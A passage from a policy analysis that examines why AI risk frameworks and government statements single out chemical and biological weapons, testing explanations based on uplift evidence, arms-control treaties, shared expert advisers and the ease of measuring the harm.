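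Justifying a harm's place on a list requires some reason to think that AI could contribute to it. Precaution alone is not enough, since people can imagine catastrophes of almost any kind. The demonstrations of 2023 provided such a reason for biology and chemistry. The argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because the main obstacle to building them is scarce material.

A second reply is that some of the harm would be irreversible. Developers can often fix a faulty product after the first complaints, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. This is a strong argument for testing before release, though it applies best to biological weapons, because chemical and radiological attacks do not spread from person to person.

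Supporters of the list can also point to results that came after CDT Europe's comments. Novices have done several times better on biology problems with AI than without it, and a major developer has concluded that its models can help people make known weapons. The laboratory trial suggests caution about how far these results carry over to practical work. The drafters of 2024 could not have relied on them, because they were not yet available.

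CDT Europe's objection was also a stronger argument against expensive safeguards than against testing. A company cannot find out whether its model adds risk without assessing it, and the Code requires that assessment first. The result also depends on what the model is compared with, since each new model may add little to the last even as the total uplift grows.

Governments certainly copied wording from one another, but if evidence of uplift did not start the spread, something else must explain why they so readily agreed to list this particular harm.

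### Did the treaties make agreement cheap?

States had already banned biological and chemical weapons, so a government that named them as an AI risk was repeating its own position and was unlikely to offend an ally or an industry. By contrast, governments disagree about what counts as disinformation or unfair bias.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement fits this explanation well, since ministers named only the two kinds of weapon that have their own comprehensive bans. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear arms, and no treaty specifically bans radiological weapons. China's list also follows the language of arms control.

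Two facts weaken the treaty explanation. Cyberattack is named just as widely, in the White House commitments, the G7 code, the EU Code and most company frameworks, although no comparable treaty bans it. Governments have also sometimes avoided naming chemical and biological weapons despite agreeing to ban them. The Bletchley Declaration mentions only "biotechnology", even though naming biological weapons should have been as easy there as at Seoul six months later. South Korea, Japan and India have joined both conventions but left the weapons out of their main AI laws or guidelines.

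The treaties also cannot explain the timing, since they were decades old by 2023. They probably do explain why almost nobody objected once someone raised the subject.

Although the bans on chemical and biological weapons make it easy to agree on this danger, they also make the danger hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who study AI help with real weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or weapons treaties, so they often test AI on harmless substitutes.

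### Did the same experts advise everyone?

The people and organisations working on the evidence and on the policy overlap considerably. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the *International AI Safety Report* and the Code's working group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake chaired the Code's working group on governance and is a senior adviser to the report. SecureBio helped run the trial on computer tasks and has contracts to develop biological tests for the US government and the EU. Nemesys Insights worked on Amazon's study and is a subcontractor on the EU's CBRN contract.

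The report also reaches many governments directly. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute help run its secretariat. Researchers use similar lists when they set priorities. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on biological and chemical security, and calls for uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

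Government AI safety institutes made this community more official. The UK and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and an international network of institutes first met a year later. The institutes test models for dangerous capabilities and compare methods, so they could easily have spread a common view of which dangers matter.

The dates rule out the institutes as the origin. The White House and the G7 had named the weapons before the institutes existed, and EU negotiators had the passage in a draft only weeks after the first two institutes were announced. Individual experts may have advised officials earlier, but there is no clear public record of who persuaded whom.

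Countries that received the same advice did not end up with similar lists, which counts against this explanation. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia all joined the network and nominated members of the report's advisory panel, but none names these weapons in its main AI law or general guidance, apart from Japan's reference to the G7 code. Shared advice seems to have influenced how governments test for the danger much more than whether they put it in their laws.

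The concern could still be well founded even where shared advisers did influence the lists. Experts can spread good evidence as well as fashionable worries, and Bengio's team was open about how uncertain the evidence is.

### Did officials choose a harm that companies could test for?

A regulator needs a way to check whether a company has done its job. Biological risk can be assessed with exam questions, practice tasks and trials with volunteers, while there is no agreed test for damage to democracy. OpenAI made "measurable" one of its conditions for tracking a risk, and the drafters of the Code briefly used a similar criterion.

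If test evidence had put these weapons on the lists, the tests would have come first, and the harms that are easiest to test would have appeared on the most lists. In 2023 there were hardly any good tests of biological uplift. Biden's executive order told officials to develop tests for these threats, and the European Commission later paid contractors to do the same. In both cases, governments named the danger and then looked for a way to measure it.

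Ease of measurement doesn't explain how other harms were treated either. The Code's drafters took discrimination off their main list, although bias is relatively easy to measure, and kept nuclear uplift, which is very hard to measure in public. Ministers at Seoul left cyberattack out of their examples, although it is easier to test than biological uplift.

Testability explains what companies do with a harm once it is listed better than it explains why the harm was listed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) could state that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cyberattack. In its 2025 announcements on biology, OpenAI had said only that it was taking precautions although it lacked definitive evidence. It has published no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is also on the EU's list.
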